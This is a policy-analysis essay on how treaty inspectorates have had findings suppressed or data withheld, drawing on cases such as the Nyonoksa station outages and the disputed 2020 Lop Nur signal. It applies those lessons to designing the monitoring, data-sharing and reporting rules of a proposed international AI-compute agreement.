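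US law gives the public a right to request government records. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework on 7 August and then sued to enforce its request, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The government handed over 132 pages in September, but they revealed very little of the framework, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*.

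The refusal came in a letter of 30 October, which became public in early November. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration was declining to produce key documents despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the administration withheld 30 records in full, totaling 60 pages, including the seven-page framework itself. The government cited exemptions for classified information, material protected by other laws, and privileged internal documents.

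Keeping the framework secret makes suppression harder to detect, because outsiders cannot tell what tests the government should be running or what it should do with the results. The secrecy does not itself suppress a finding about any model, since the framework is a set of rules.

In June, officials reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main AI testing unit, to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration carried out a new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays this from a Wall Street Journal story with unnamed sources. If the story is right, an order from above stopped distribution of the reports, which automatic release should prevent. But a rule made by the administration itself would have given little protection, since the administration could also have suspended the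 rule.

Under public records law, unlike automatic release, somebody has to ask for a document, and the office that holds it decides first whether an exemption applies. Twelve weeks passed between Protect Democracy's request and the refusal. A court can overrule the government, but an AI inspectorate might have no court above it. If its head could apply broad exemptions for security and internal discussion, a duty to release could protect very little.

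### Which kinds of suppression a release duty stops

It is impossible to say how often inspection bodies bury results, because the only known cases are those that someone leaked or investigated. The first premise therefore rests on solid examples rather than a measured rate. In the North Korea panel's case alone, states used their power over publication to block two reports, one in 2011 and one in 2018.

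Automatic release works well against blocking and delay because the report goes out even if someone wants it withheld. The rule would have made both of the panel's reports public, and the American testing unit's reviews too if the officials who ordered the pause had been unable to suspend the rule.

A duty to release findings does not undo changes made before the release. The World Bank's altered ranking would have met any publication deadline. The duty also does not help once a state has closed the body down, as Russia did with the panel. Haley told the Security Council that Russia had earlier ended an international investigation into chemical weapons in Syria in the same way, after the investigation blamed the Syrian government. The duty could make closure more tempting, because a state that can no longer stop a single report may decide to get rid of the inspectors.

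### Pressure that moves earlier

The main objection to automatic release follows from these limits: a powerful state that cannot stop a report from going out has more reason to influence what goes into it. In the earlier example of the data centre with 10 million unexplained chip-hours, a technician working under a discretionary rule can write "probable undeclared training run" in a draft and leave the head of the Secretariat to worry about the consequences. Under automatic release, the same words will reach every Party on a fixed date, so senior staff may ask for "discrepancy in the registry" instead. The technician may also choose this wording unprompted, or put off the comparison that would reveal the gap.

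Self-censorship of this kind would be hard to detect, because no stronger draft would exist. An inspectorate could lose analysis as blunt as the one IAEA officials wrote on Iran, which they did not have to publish. If every draft had gone to the Board automatically, they might have written something blander or told ElBaradei their views in conversation.

Early pressure is harder to apply than late pressure, which answers part of this objection. A state can stop a finished report by influencing one official or casting one vote, and it knows what it is trying to stop. To shape the earlier work, it must influence more people, possibly before anyone knows the result. The aides at the World Bank could act in October 2017 because the research department had told them China's ranking three weeks before publication. Without that preview, they could have complained about the method but would not have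 known how many places China needed to gain.

To end such previews, Machen and colleagues advised the Bank to consider keeping the rankings within the team until the report was final. An AI inspectorate could do the same and then release the result to everyone at once, so that neither its own head nor the accused state saw it early. But the accused state could not then correct an honest mistake in the report before its rivals read it. The test-ban treaty carries the opposite risk because it gives the inspected state 48 hours with the draft. A compromise would let the state comment in that time but require the inspectorate to print the comments beside the original text, which only the inspectors could change.

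Three further measures would make early interference easier to see.

The phrase "discrepancy in the registry" hides less if the Parties receive the registry and the power readings along with the finding, just as members of the test-ban organisation receive the signals behind each bulletin. Releasing raw data works best for measurements, since Parties can repeat a calculation but cannot easily check an interview. It would have been a poor remedy in the Iranian case, where releasing the smuggled material might have exposed the people who supplied it.

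An inspector who thinks managers have weakened a conclusion could attach a statement to the report, as the test-ban treaty already allows. The majority would have to answer it. The answer matters as much as the dissent because a dissenting inspector may have seen only part of the evidence, as the Douma dispute shows. But a right to dissent helps only if inspectors dare to use it. Every member of the North Korea panel signed the amended report, and the World Bank's employees kept quiet for more than two years. Inspectors would need long contracts and protection from dismissal, and no government should have a say in whether they keep their jobs.

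The inspectorate would log each change to a draft, including when it was made, who asked for it and why, and would send this log to the Parties with the report. To stop anyone from rewriting the log later, the inspectorate could publish a cryptographic commitment to each draft, a short code that lets others check that the text hasn't changed without revealing it in advance. In the World Bank's case, a log would have shown three changes to China's data after a manager had approved the report, which readers could have found suspicious without knowing anything about Chinese loan law.

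Logs do not capture conversations. The investigators at the World Bank could not recover messages from employees' phones, because the Bank wipes the phones when staff leave or change devices. They learned only from interviews that Georgieva had thanked a manager for resolving the problem with China when she collected a copy of the report in the manager's driveway on the weekend before publication. An inspectorate could require staff to record any approach from a government or a superior about a pending finding, but those most afraid of retaliation would be the least likely to comply.

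None of these measures deals with inspectors who avoid looking, because a comparison that nobody makes leaves no log entry and no report to dissent from. The agreement itself would have to make such checks mandatory. It could require the inspectorate to compare the registry with the power readings at every declared site each month and to release the number of unexplained chip-hours, even when it is zero. Every Party could then see when a number was missing. The technician could report a gap of 10 million chip-hours without accusing anyone, and a supervisor who wanted to hide it would have to falsify a figure that other governments could check.

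A fixed routine cannot cover everything. Inspectors would still have to decide whether to follow up a whistleblower's tip about an undeclared site, and a cautious Secretariat could choose not to.

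## Withholding data before it reaches the inspectorate

If a host government stops the data on its own territory, there will be no draft for it to dispute or report for it to block. Russia appears to have done this to the test-ban organisation in August 2019, when radiation-monitoring stations across the country stopped transmitting within days of a nuclear accident. The case tests the third premise of the argument for automatic release, which is that the data reach the inspectorate.

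### The explosion at Nyonoksa

On 8 August 2019, an explosion at a military test site near Nyonoksa, a village on the White Sea, killed at least five employees of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. Radiation in parts of the nearby city of Severodvinsk briefly rose to about 16 times its usual level. Rosatom mentioned only "isotopic power sources". Most outside analysts concluded that the device was a Burevestnik, a cruise missile powered by a small nuclear reactor. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) places the accident during the recovery of a test missile.

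The CTBTO confirmed on 10 August that four of its stations had detected the blast, according to The Moscow Times' *4 Russian Nuclear Monitors ‘Went Silent’ Following Rocket Explosion* (2019). One was a seismic station and three were infrasound stations, and none could show what had exploded. Radionuclide stations might have, because the mix of isotopes in the air differs between a reactor, an atomic battery and a bomb. Russia had seven radionuclide stations in operation. Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019) points out that the Defence Ministry ran them and had also conducted the missile test.

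Five of the seven stations stopped transmitting. Lassina Zerbo, then head of the CTBTO, published a simulation of the radioactive plume. The University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)* lists when the plume would have reached each station.

| Station | Stopped transmitting | Simulated arrival of the plume | Status around 20 August |
|---|---|---|---|
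| Dubna | 10 August | 10 August, midday | Still off |
| Kirov | 10 August | 11 August, midday | Still off |
| Zalesovo | 13 August | 13 August, evening | Accounts conflict |
| Bilibino | 13 August | Possibly 15–18 August | Back on |
| Peleduy | By 13 August | Not listed | Back on |
| Ussuriysk and Kamchatka | Did not stop | Away from its path | On |

The CTBTO contacted the operators of Dubna and Kirov at once, and Russian officials blamed "communication & network issues" (Gordon, 2019, *RUSSIAN NUCLEAR MONITORING STATIONS WENT SILENT AFTER MISSILE BLAST*). On 20 August, the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said instead that sending the data was "strictly voluntary" and that the CTBTO's mandate did not extend to weapons development (Webb, 2019, *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*). His first point had some legal basis, since the treaty is not in force. But a government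 has little reason to argue that sending data is voluntary if a network fault stopped the transmission.

Zerbo announced the same day that Peleduy and Bilibino were working again and "backfilling data", or sending in the readings from the days they had missed. He also praised the "excellent cooperation" of the Russian operators (The Moscow Times, *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says*, 2019). It is unclear whether Dubna and Kirov, the two stations closest to the accident, ever filled in their missing days. Anne Pellegrino of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a research centre in California, thought it likely that the stations had kept recording without passing on the results (Bushuev and Lasica, *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?*, 2019).

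Later that month Russia's own weather service published a notice listing four short-lived isotopes it had found in Severodvinsk, and afterwards deleted the notice. The isotopes pointed to nuclear fission and therefore to a reactor, but they revealed little about the reactor's design, which the Defence Ministry probably wanted to protect.

### The odds of five separate failures

Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, a scientist at the James Martin Center, calculated the odds that five stations had broken down by coincidence. He found it extraordinarily unlikely that they would independently stop within days of each other, and even less likely that they would do so just after a nearby radiological accident (Pollack 2019, *Guest Post*).

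The calculation assumes that the stations fail independently, and an example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose each of the seven stations has a 10 per cent chance of an outage in any given week, which is a high estimate. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least five stations fail in the same week is about 1 in 5,700. But if the stations share a piece of equipment whose failure stops most of them, and it fails one week in ten years, that single fault is about eleven times as likely as five separate breakdowns. The calculation therefore rules out coincidental failures at five sites, but not the network fault that Russia blamed.

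Systems that look independent often share a weak point. In 1961, every communication line between the headquarters of the US bomber force and the country's air-defence command failed at once, and bomber crews across the United States started their engines. The military believed the lines followed separate routes, but all of them ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated, according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation.

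The pattern of the Russian outages is better evidence of a deliberate shutdown than their number. One broken link would probably have stopped the stations together, but they stopped over about three days, roughly as the plume moved east. The two that kept working were the two that Meduza places away from the plume. A fault that spared two of the seven stations at random would have had a 1 in 21 chance of sparing that pair. This is not conclusive, because both stations are near the Pacific coast and may have used a different line from the other five, but a deliberate shutdown is still by far the most likely explanation.

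### China's missing year

The U.S. State Department made a similar accusation against China in its *2020 Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2020). The report says that China had "frequently blocked" data from its monitoring stations, which had sent nothing for more than a year before August 2019. It lists this among the reasons for suspecting very small nuclear tests at Lop Nur, but concedes that there were "other, more plausible explanations" for the missing data.

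China's Foreign Ministry called the US allegations groundless and declined to refute them in detail (Tate, *US concerned about China's activities at Lop Nur nuclear weapons test site*). A CTBTO spokeswoman, however, said that the stations had stopped transmitting in 2018, when their testing and certification ended, and that all five certified stations resumed in August 2019 after the CTBTO agreed contracts with their operators (Fox Business, *Possible Chinese nuclear testing stirs US concern*). The next US report repeated the concern about Lop Nur but left out the claim about the data (Arms Control Today, *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*).

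The CTBTO's account is more convincing because it explains both when the data stopped and when they came back. But it is not very reassuring, because a government can make contract talks last as long as it likes, and the other members received nothing from those stations for over a year. An AI agreement could prevent this by requiring meters to keep transmitting while the two sides argue about who pays.

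### What the other members could still see

Equal distribution did not make Russia release its data, but all 184 states that had signed the treaty could see that the stations had stopped sending it. The Secretariat could not have hidden this even if it had wanted to. The public found out because Zerbo answered a journalist's email and posted the simulation online. No rule required this, and Russia accused the CTBTO of meddling. Jeffrey Lewis, a colleague of Pellegrino's, saw a benefit in the affair: "Making guilty parties act guilty is an under-appreciated aspect of verification."

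The accident was not a nuclear test, and Russia had not broken the test ban, so anyone who took the missing data as a sign of a secret test would have been wrong. A gap in the data suggests at most that a government has something to hide, which may have nothing to do with the agreement.

Equal distribution may also have given Russia its motive to withhold the data, since any reading that reached Vienna would have gone to the United States as well. Russia might have let the data through if they had gone to the Secretariat alone, although a ministry guarding a new weapon might not have trusted the Secretariat either.

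Sensors outside Russia made the shutdown less useful. Lewis told Reuters that the network is too dense for one country to hide an event by withholding data (Dawn, *Global network's nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast*, 2019). Rofer (2020) notes that more distant stations gave early warning of the accident. In 2017, monitors across Europe had detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* (2019) reports that scientists traced it to a reprocessing plant in southwestern Russia, which denied responsibility. ThePrint reported that the disputed signals from the Lop Nur area in June 2020 reached a station in Kazakhstan, outside China's control.

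### Gaps in a data centre's records

Unlike a nuclear test, computation produces no fallout that a neighbouring country could collect. A large training run draws power and gives off heat that a satellite might detect, but neither the power use nor the heat shows what the chips are calculating. The sensors that could show this would be inside buildings that the host controls.

Even short gaps would matter there. The 50,000-chip site in the earlier example could complete a run at the 10^25 FLOP cap in just under six days. If its meters delivered 88 per cent of their data, as the test-ban network's primary seismic stations did in 2024, they would miss 86 hours in a 30-day month, or 4.3 million chip-hours. Two such months would be enough to hide a forbidden run of 7 million chip-hours. Even at 98 per cent, the standard in the network's specifications, the missing hours would add up to a full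 run within ten months. The inspectorate would therefore need to keep a running total of gaps at each site as well as limit the length of any single gap.

Signed data would be the cheapest protection. Each meter would sign its readings, as the test-ban stations do, and would also number them and keep a copy. An operator who deleted some would leave a gap in the numbering. A cut data cable would only delay the data, because the meter could send its stored copies once the line was working again. Expired keys, drifting clocks and failed software updates would cause false alarms. Each should be easy to resolve, though there could be many in the first months. Signatures would not expose an operator who ran a power cable around the meter, since the readings would be correctly signed but too low.

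Tamper-evident devices partly solve that problem. They show when someone has opened or moved them, for example through a seal that nobody can replace unnoticed or a switch that erases the key when the case opens. But if all 50,000 chips had one, and each gave one false alarm every ten years, the site would produce 5,000 false alarms a year, or about 14 a day. A hundred sealed meters on the power lines would produce only ten a year at the same rate, but would reveal much less about what the chips were doing. Repairs would set off more alarms. An operator could announce repairs in advance, but a dishonest one could use them as cover for tampering.

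Overlapping sensors force an operator to defeat several devices at once. Suppose three meters measure the same power supply, and each has a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm each month. If any one alarm starts an inquiry, the site will face a needless inquiry in about 6 per cent of months. If two must agree, the figure falls to about 0.1 per cent, but an operator can then disable one meter without triggering an inquiry. The lower figure depends on the meters being independent. Three meters on one cable will all stop when the cable fails, and the inspectorate would face a dispute like the one over the Russian network. At least one meter should have its own power supply and its own link, preferably one that the host does not run.

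None of this equipment can force a state to transmit data. The agreement would have to require transmission from its first day, so that no minister could call it voluntary, and set consequences for any gap in the data. Under one possible rule, software would notify every Party when a site had sent no data for an hour. The operator would then have a day to deliver the stored readings. If they did not arrive, inspectors would go to the site without the vote that the test-ban treaty requires before an inspection.

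If the inspectorate monitored 200 sites, and each lost its link for more than a day once a year for ordinary reasons, the rule would cause almost four wasted trips a week. If stored readings explained nine in ten of these gaps, about 20 inspections a year would remain, nearly all of them finding nothing. An inspectorate could probably manage that many. The notices may be the bigger problem, because governments that receive hundreds of harmless ones a year may stop reading them.

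The rule must also define what counts as an explanation. If the head of the Secretariat could accept "network issues", the explanation Russia offered in 2019, a powerful state would again have one official to press. It would be safer to accept only the missing readings, with valid signatures, or readings from an independent sensor that cover the same hours. An honest operator whose meter burned out along with its memory would then have to undergo an inspection.

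Automatic notices carry a different risk when relations are bad. If a rival's meters stopped reporting, a government might think the rival had begun a secret training run and start one of its own. It might also cut a cable itself to get inspectors into the rival's data centre. Parties would need a quick way to check what had happened without using the failed link. When the link to a warning station in Greenland failed in 1961, the crew of a bomber already in the air nearby radioed the station and reported that no attack had taken place.

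## Shared data and disputed meaning in the Lop Nur case of June 2020

On 22 June 2020, a seismic station in eastern Kazakhstan recorded two very small tremors from western China, twelve seconds apart. The station is part of the nuclear test-ban treaty's monitoring network, so every state that had signed the treaty could obtain the recording. More than five years later, the United States said the tremors came from a secret nuclear test at Lop Nur. China denies this.

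Because the recipients got the data, the case tests the last two premises of the argument for automatic release, which are that recipients can tell what the data mean and that a state loses something when others know it has broken the rules.

### The accusation and the denial

Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, said in Geneva on 6 February 2026 that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and was preparing others with yields equal to hundreds of tons of TNT. The last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals had expired the day before. He said China had hidden its tests by "decoupling", or muffling the blast in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy enters the rock. The text of his statement is in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026).

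DiNanno gave no time of day and no measurements. Another State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, supplied them on 17 February. He said the tremor had a magnitude of 2.75 and came from Lop Nur, about 720 kilometres from the station. He said there was "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion" (NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026)). Six days later he called it only a "probable explosion" (Tribune Chronicle's *US sheds light on its allegation of Chinese nuclear test* (2026)).

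The June 2020 signal was extremely faint. Ten known Chinese tests between 1990 and 1996 had magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5, according to the Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026). Each whole step in magnitude means waves ten times as large, so even the weakest of those tests shook the ground more than a hundred times as strongly as the 2020 event.

China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing, as Liang reported in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026). President Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, and DiNanno mentioned this announcement just before accusing China.

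### Two statements from Vienna

Robert Floyd, the head of the test-ban organisation (CTBTO), described the network's data in two statements that are hard to reconcile. On 6 February, he said that the network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear test on 22 June 2020, and that later, more detailed analyses had not changed this. On 17 February, he confirmed that the network had detected two very small events at 09:18 UTC and gave coordinates for both. The network can identify nuclear tests of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb. Both events were far below that level, so it was "not possible to assess the cause of these events with confidence".

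Each statement can be defended on its own. Floyd mentioned the 500-tonne level on 6 February too, and a careful reader could have worked out that a smaller test might have escaped notice. But most people would have taken the first statement as clearing China. Analysts at a Washington think tank, who had found no sign of a test themselves, cited it as support. The second statement left open the possibility of a test, which the first had seemed to rule out.

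Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds the change unexplained and suspects some contact between Washington and the Secretariat, because the second statement came out on the day Yeaw gave the details. A simpler explanation is that Yeaw had just made the exact time public and Floyd was answering journalists' questions about it. It is unclear whether the Secretariat already knew on 6 February about the two tremors, although the reference to more detailed analyses suggests that somebody had gone back to the data from the day they occurred. If so, the Secretariat chose to leave them out, but nothing shows that a government asked it to.

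Sharing the data limited the effect of this choice. Any signatory could check Floyd's words against the recording, and specialists in Norway published their own reading two days after Yeaw gave the time. The public could not check Floyd's words during the eleven days between the statements.

Journalists would ask an AI inspectorate similar questions. If they asked about the site with 10 million unexplained chip-hours, its head could truthfully answer that inspectors had found no run above the limit, and most people would conclude that the records were in order. The agreement could prevent this by requiring any public statement about a site to give the size of the unexplained gap, the smallest violation the monitoring can detect, and the explanations inspectors have been unable to rule out.

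### What independent analysts could establish

The Norwegian specialists work for NORSAR, a foundation that watches for nuclear tests. They compared the signal's P-waves with its S-waves, the method that had distinguished North Korea's 2006 test from an earthquake. The P-waves were relatively strong, as they are in an explosion. But Liang quotes NORSAR's warning that natural earthquakes can produce the same pattern, particularly when only one good station has recorded them. An earthquake sends out waves unevenly, and a single station may lie in a direction where the S-waves are weak. NORSAR also could not determine the location precisely, and concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the allegation.

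The same comparison works much better on a larger event, such as the magnitude 4.8 tremor close to the test site in February 2022. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor earthquake*, examined recordings from several stations in central Asia and found that the waves looked more like those of earlier earthquakes in the region than like those of China's past nuclear tests.

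Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, searched the network's data with waveform cross-correlation, a more sensitive technique. Two events in nearly the same place produce waves of nearly the same shape at a given station, so software can slide the recording of a known event along the station's data and mark where the shapes match, even if the new signal is almost lost in the noise. This can lower the detection level about tenfold.

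Kitov did not know the time of the alleged test, so Kitov searched three days of data from the region around Lop Nur, using 76 known events as templates. The search found 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June. Two-thirds of the 30 fell between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m. UTC, which suggests mining and other industry. No analyst has reviewed these detections, and Kitov does not identify any of them as the disputed signal. At regional distances a template matches only events within several kilometres of the original, so the method could miss a test in a new location.

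Satellite images were no more conclusive. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, compared pictures of the northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. A test could still have taken place elsewhere on the site or left no trace visible from above. Public earthquake databases also listed no event at Lop Nur on the day of the disputed signal. The nearest entry was a magnitude 4.1 earthquake about 200 kilometres away, 80 minutes after the signal.

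Equal data distribution does not cover China's own seismometers or American intelligence. Better evidence probably exists in China, where the China Earthquake Administration runs a large network of seismometers that outsiders can rarely use. Paul Richards, a geophysicist at Columbia University, argues in Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) that data from more stations could settle the matter. The United States may also have more evidence, but Yeaw declined to tell NPR whether the country had any intelligence beyond the seismic readings. The Washington Post reported in March that US agencies believe China carried out a series of very small tests in recent years, according to UNITED24 Media's *Is China Quietly Testing Nuclear Weapons Despite the Global Ban*.

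### How large a test the signal could hide

NORSAR estimated that the tremors matched an explosion of 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT, and the State Department estimated 10. If China muffled an explosion, the real yield was larger by an amount that depends on the rock. According to a 2012 report by the US National Academies of Sciences, which Liang cites, the greatest muffling on record was by a factor of 70, in a salt dome, and a factor of 20 to 40 is expected in harder rock.

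| Yield suggested by the signal | Actual yield if muffled 20 times | If muffled 40 times | If muffled 70 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tonnes | 60 tonnes | 120 tonnes | 210 tonnes |
| 10 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 400 tonnes | 700 tonnes |
| 15 tonnes | 300 tonnes | 600 tonnes | 1,050 tonnes |

Analysts disagree about which column applies. Rodgers and Bermudez consider Lop Nur suitable for decoupling because of its salt lake, while Liang notes that China's earlier tests there took place in granite and other rock. The difference matters militarily because, according to the National Academies, explosions under 100 tonnes are useful mainly for safety tests and simple low-yield devices, while larger ones could help a country improve its warhead designs.

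*China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (Rombach, 2026) leans towards a nuclear test. Rombach multiplies the State Department's figure of 10 tonnes by 20 to 40 and argues that the resulting yield of 200 to 400 tonnes is too large for the non-nuclear experiments that the treaty permits. But the multiplication assumes that China muffled the blast, and China would have had little reason to do so unless it had something to hide. Without that assumption, the signal could have come from an earthquake or, as the nuclear analyst Christopher Wright told *Science*, from a few tonnes of ordinary explosive.

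Rombach also argues from the twelve-second gap between the tremors. An underground explosion leaves a cavity that may collapse soon afterwards and cause a second tremor. This fits the recording, but a cavity collapses where the explosion was, and the coordinates in the second CTBTO statement are almost 60 kilometres apart. Osugi puts them more than 100 kilometres from the test site, although Rombach places the event directly beneath it. With so few recordings, the coordinates may be badly wrong, so they do not rule out a test, but they are a poor basis for asserting that one took place.

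An inspection might have found a cavity or radioactive gas, but no inspection was possible because the treaty is not in force. Even if it were, inspectors would have struggled to decide where to look, since its protocol allows an inspection area no more than 50 kilometres across, too small to include both sets of coordinates.

### Five years without a debate

All the signatories could obtain the recording from June 2020 onwards, yet there was no public argument about it until February 2026.

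One reason is that the tremors never appeared in the reviewed bulletin. For the region Kitov studied, the bulletin listed a single event that day, the larger earthquake 80 minutes later. Only one station had a good recording of the tremors, and the bulletin requires three. A government that relied on the bulletins would have seen nothing unusual, and would have had to search the raw data with its own software to find the signal.

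The United States has the experts to identify such a signal in the shared data, but it is unknown when they did so. The State Department's compliance report of April 2025 did not mention the alleged test, according to TWZ's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges*. Officials may have recognised the signal only after that report, perhaps with newer analytical tools, or they may have known about it for years and waited until an accusation suited them. Equal distribution kept the Secretariat from choosing when the finding came out, but in practice it left that choice to the government best able to interpret the data.

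Still, because the data were shared, China could not hide the signal once Yeaw had given its time, and the United States could not persuade NORSAR or the Secretariat that it proved a test. If the United States alone had held the recording, everyone else would have had to take its word or China's. The fourth premise therefore holds for a signal's existence, which outsiders confirmed within days, but not for its cause.

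### What the accusation cost China

DiNanno's speech quoted the strategist Fred Iklé, who argued in 1961 that the consequences of a detected violation determine whether the violator gains in the end. By that standard, China has lost little. President Trump made a state visit to Beijing in May 2026, three months after the accusation. AsiaOne's *China detains US seismologist who has studied North Korean nuclear tests* (2026) cited a US source who in July described Trump's relationship with Xi Jinping as very good and said that "no one issue is defining". The source was talking about a detained American, but the remark would apply equally to Lop Nur.

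This is weak evidence against the fifth premise, because nobody has proved that China broke the ban. Governments that want good relations with Beijing can point to the doubts. A clear violation might have had worse consequences for China, but even the disputed charge did some damage to its reputation. Rombach thinks China's failure to offer a convincing explanation makes the charge more credible, and urges Germany to press for more openness.

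The greatest harm may be to the test ban. The Strategist's *Revelations of Chinese nuclear tests mark start of a new era* argues that sufficient evidence of Chinese testing would probably push other countries to test. China might welcome that because it has conducted only 45 tests, compared with 1,054 by the United States and 715 by the Soviet Union, and so would learn more from each new one. So far the United States has responded more cautiously. On 30 September 2026 it set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve its ability to detect muffled tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect* (2026).

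An AI agreement could create the same perverse incentive. If a state is caught training a model above the limit and its rivals respond by abandoning the limit, the violator keeps its head start and no longer has to hide. Penalties that leave the limit in force, such as the stricter inspections and loss of market access that Daley proposes, would make being caught worse for the violator. The agreement should also set a consequence for an unexplained gap, since a violation may never be proved. A state that could not account for its chip-hours within a month might have to accept a resident inspector at the site until it did, without anyone having to declare it guilty.

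### Who could read AI monitoring data

Most countries have some seismologists, but far fewer people know how tens of thousands of AI chips behave during a training run. Most of those people work for companies in the United States and China, the two countries an AI inspectorate would have most reason to examine. Even if a small Party received every meter reading on time, it could still depend on one of these two rivals to explain the readings, and so would not have equal access in practice.

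Experts could disagree about the 10 million unexplained chip-hours from the earlier example. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed, as assumed earlier, those hours would be enough for a run of 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the limit of 10^25. At 25 per cent, the total would be 0.9 × 10^25, and the site would be within the rules. An accuser would choose the higher figure and the host government the lower, much as analysts can choose between decoupling factors.

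The parties to an AI agreement could settle this argument in advance. They could count every unexplained chip-hour at a fixed 40 per cent of peak speed, and require any operator that claims its chips ran more slowly to prove it from its logs. A small state could then calculate the total on a spreadsheet. To tell whether the chips had been training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, it would still need experience of what each kind of work looks like in the readings.

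A shared analysis service could supply this experience. The Secretariat could run one, as the test-ban organisation does to help member states interpret events, but the service would then face the same pressure as the rest of the Secretariat. Smaller Parties could instead fund their own centre. If 30 of them shared the cost of 20 analysts, at an assumed $250,000 per analyst per year, each Party would pay about $170,000 a year. Two centres in different regions would be better than one, because a disagreement between them would show other Parties that the data were ambiguous. Rombach wants Germany and Europe to make their own assessment of the Lop Nur evidence for a similar reason.

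Any such centre would need examples to learn from. Kitov's method works only because the seismic network has recordings of earlier events to use as templates, and nobody has a comparable library for AI. The inspectorate could build one by running different kinds of permitted training jobs on a known cluster, along with ordinary customer work, and sending the labelled power and network readings to every Party. Operators change their chips and methods often, so the inspectorate would have to repeat the exercise every year or so.

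The same library could be used for training and tests. The inspectorate would send each centre a set of readings, some with a hidden run in them, and publish the scores. It should count false alarms as well as misses. Monitoring 200 sites would produce 2,400 monthly records a year. If analysts wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, they would raise about 24 false alarms a year, and if only one site cheated, nearly every alarm would be wrong. Analysts would need either a much lower error rate or a second, independent check before anyone made an accusation.

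Training cannot protect the analysts themselves. Youlin Chen, a Chinese-born American seismologist who published research on detecting North Korean nuclear tests, has been in Chinese custody since November 2024 and faces trial for spying. His wife told Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne, that officials had questioned him more than 100 times about this work, which used publicly available Chinese data. Nothing connects the arrest to the June 2020 signal. But AI specialists from China or the United States who joined a shared centre might have relatives in a country whose records they were examining. The centre could publish its readings under its own name and let analysts decline cases that involve their home country.

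## Who should receive the results: two powers, all parties or the public

An analysis centre for smaller countries would be of little use without data, and one detailed draft of an AI agreement would entitle those countries to very little. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving all monitoring results to the United States and China and letting those two governments decide most of what the other members learn. The choice of recipients affects who can still suppress a result and how many people could leak a secret.

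### A draft built around two powers

The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit organisation in California. The draft is meant to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until this can be done safely. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. That is a tenth of the limit in the earlier example and about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The 50,000-chip site in the earlier example could complete a forbidden run in about 14 hours, and its 10 million unexplained chip-hours would be enough for fourteen such runs.

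A Coalition Technical Body would serve as an inspectorate. It would answer to an Executive Council whose initial members would be the United States and China. The Council would appoint the body's Director-General and could recall them. Council members would pay the whole regular budget, and either one could veto any of the body's decisions.

Article X requires the technical body to give both governments everything it receives or generates, including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results, and says it "does not filter or withhold information" from them. The other Parties have no such right. Reports on compliance with the draft's research bans go to the Executive Council, which may invite some of the other Parties to its discussions and show them sensitive material. When the Council receives one Party's complaint about another, it provides "appropriate information". The technical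 body may also give Parties a summary of its tests on AI models.

Scher and colleagues think the United States and China will each insist on checking the other with their own analysts, because they distrust each other and would fear a secret project. They cite the nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, under which each side was responsible for verifying the other's compliance. They also want a small Council so that it can change the rules quickly as AI develops. Having fewer recipients should also reduce leaks. In the draft's introduction, they concede that verification could expose sensitive information, and in its notes they recommend collecting as little of it as possible.

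The arrangement should work well against a power that wants to hide a result from its rival. If the 50,000-chip site were in the United States, China would receive the meter readings and the technical body's analysis, and a Director-General who withheld them at Washington's request would break an explicit rule. The arrangement is weaker against secret sites because inspectors may visit a suspected site only if both Council members agree. Either power can therefore veto an inspection on its own territory, leaving no finding to share.

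The draft also allows the two powers to hide results from everyone else. If both exceeded the limit, neither would gain by telling the other Parties. Without that information, those Parties would keep to the limit and fall behind. The two could also conceal a third country's violation and use it to extract concessions privately.

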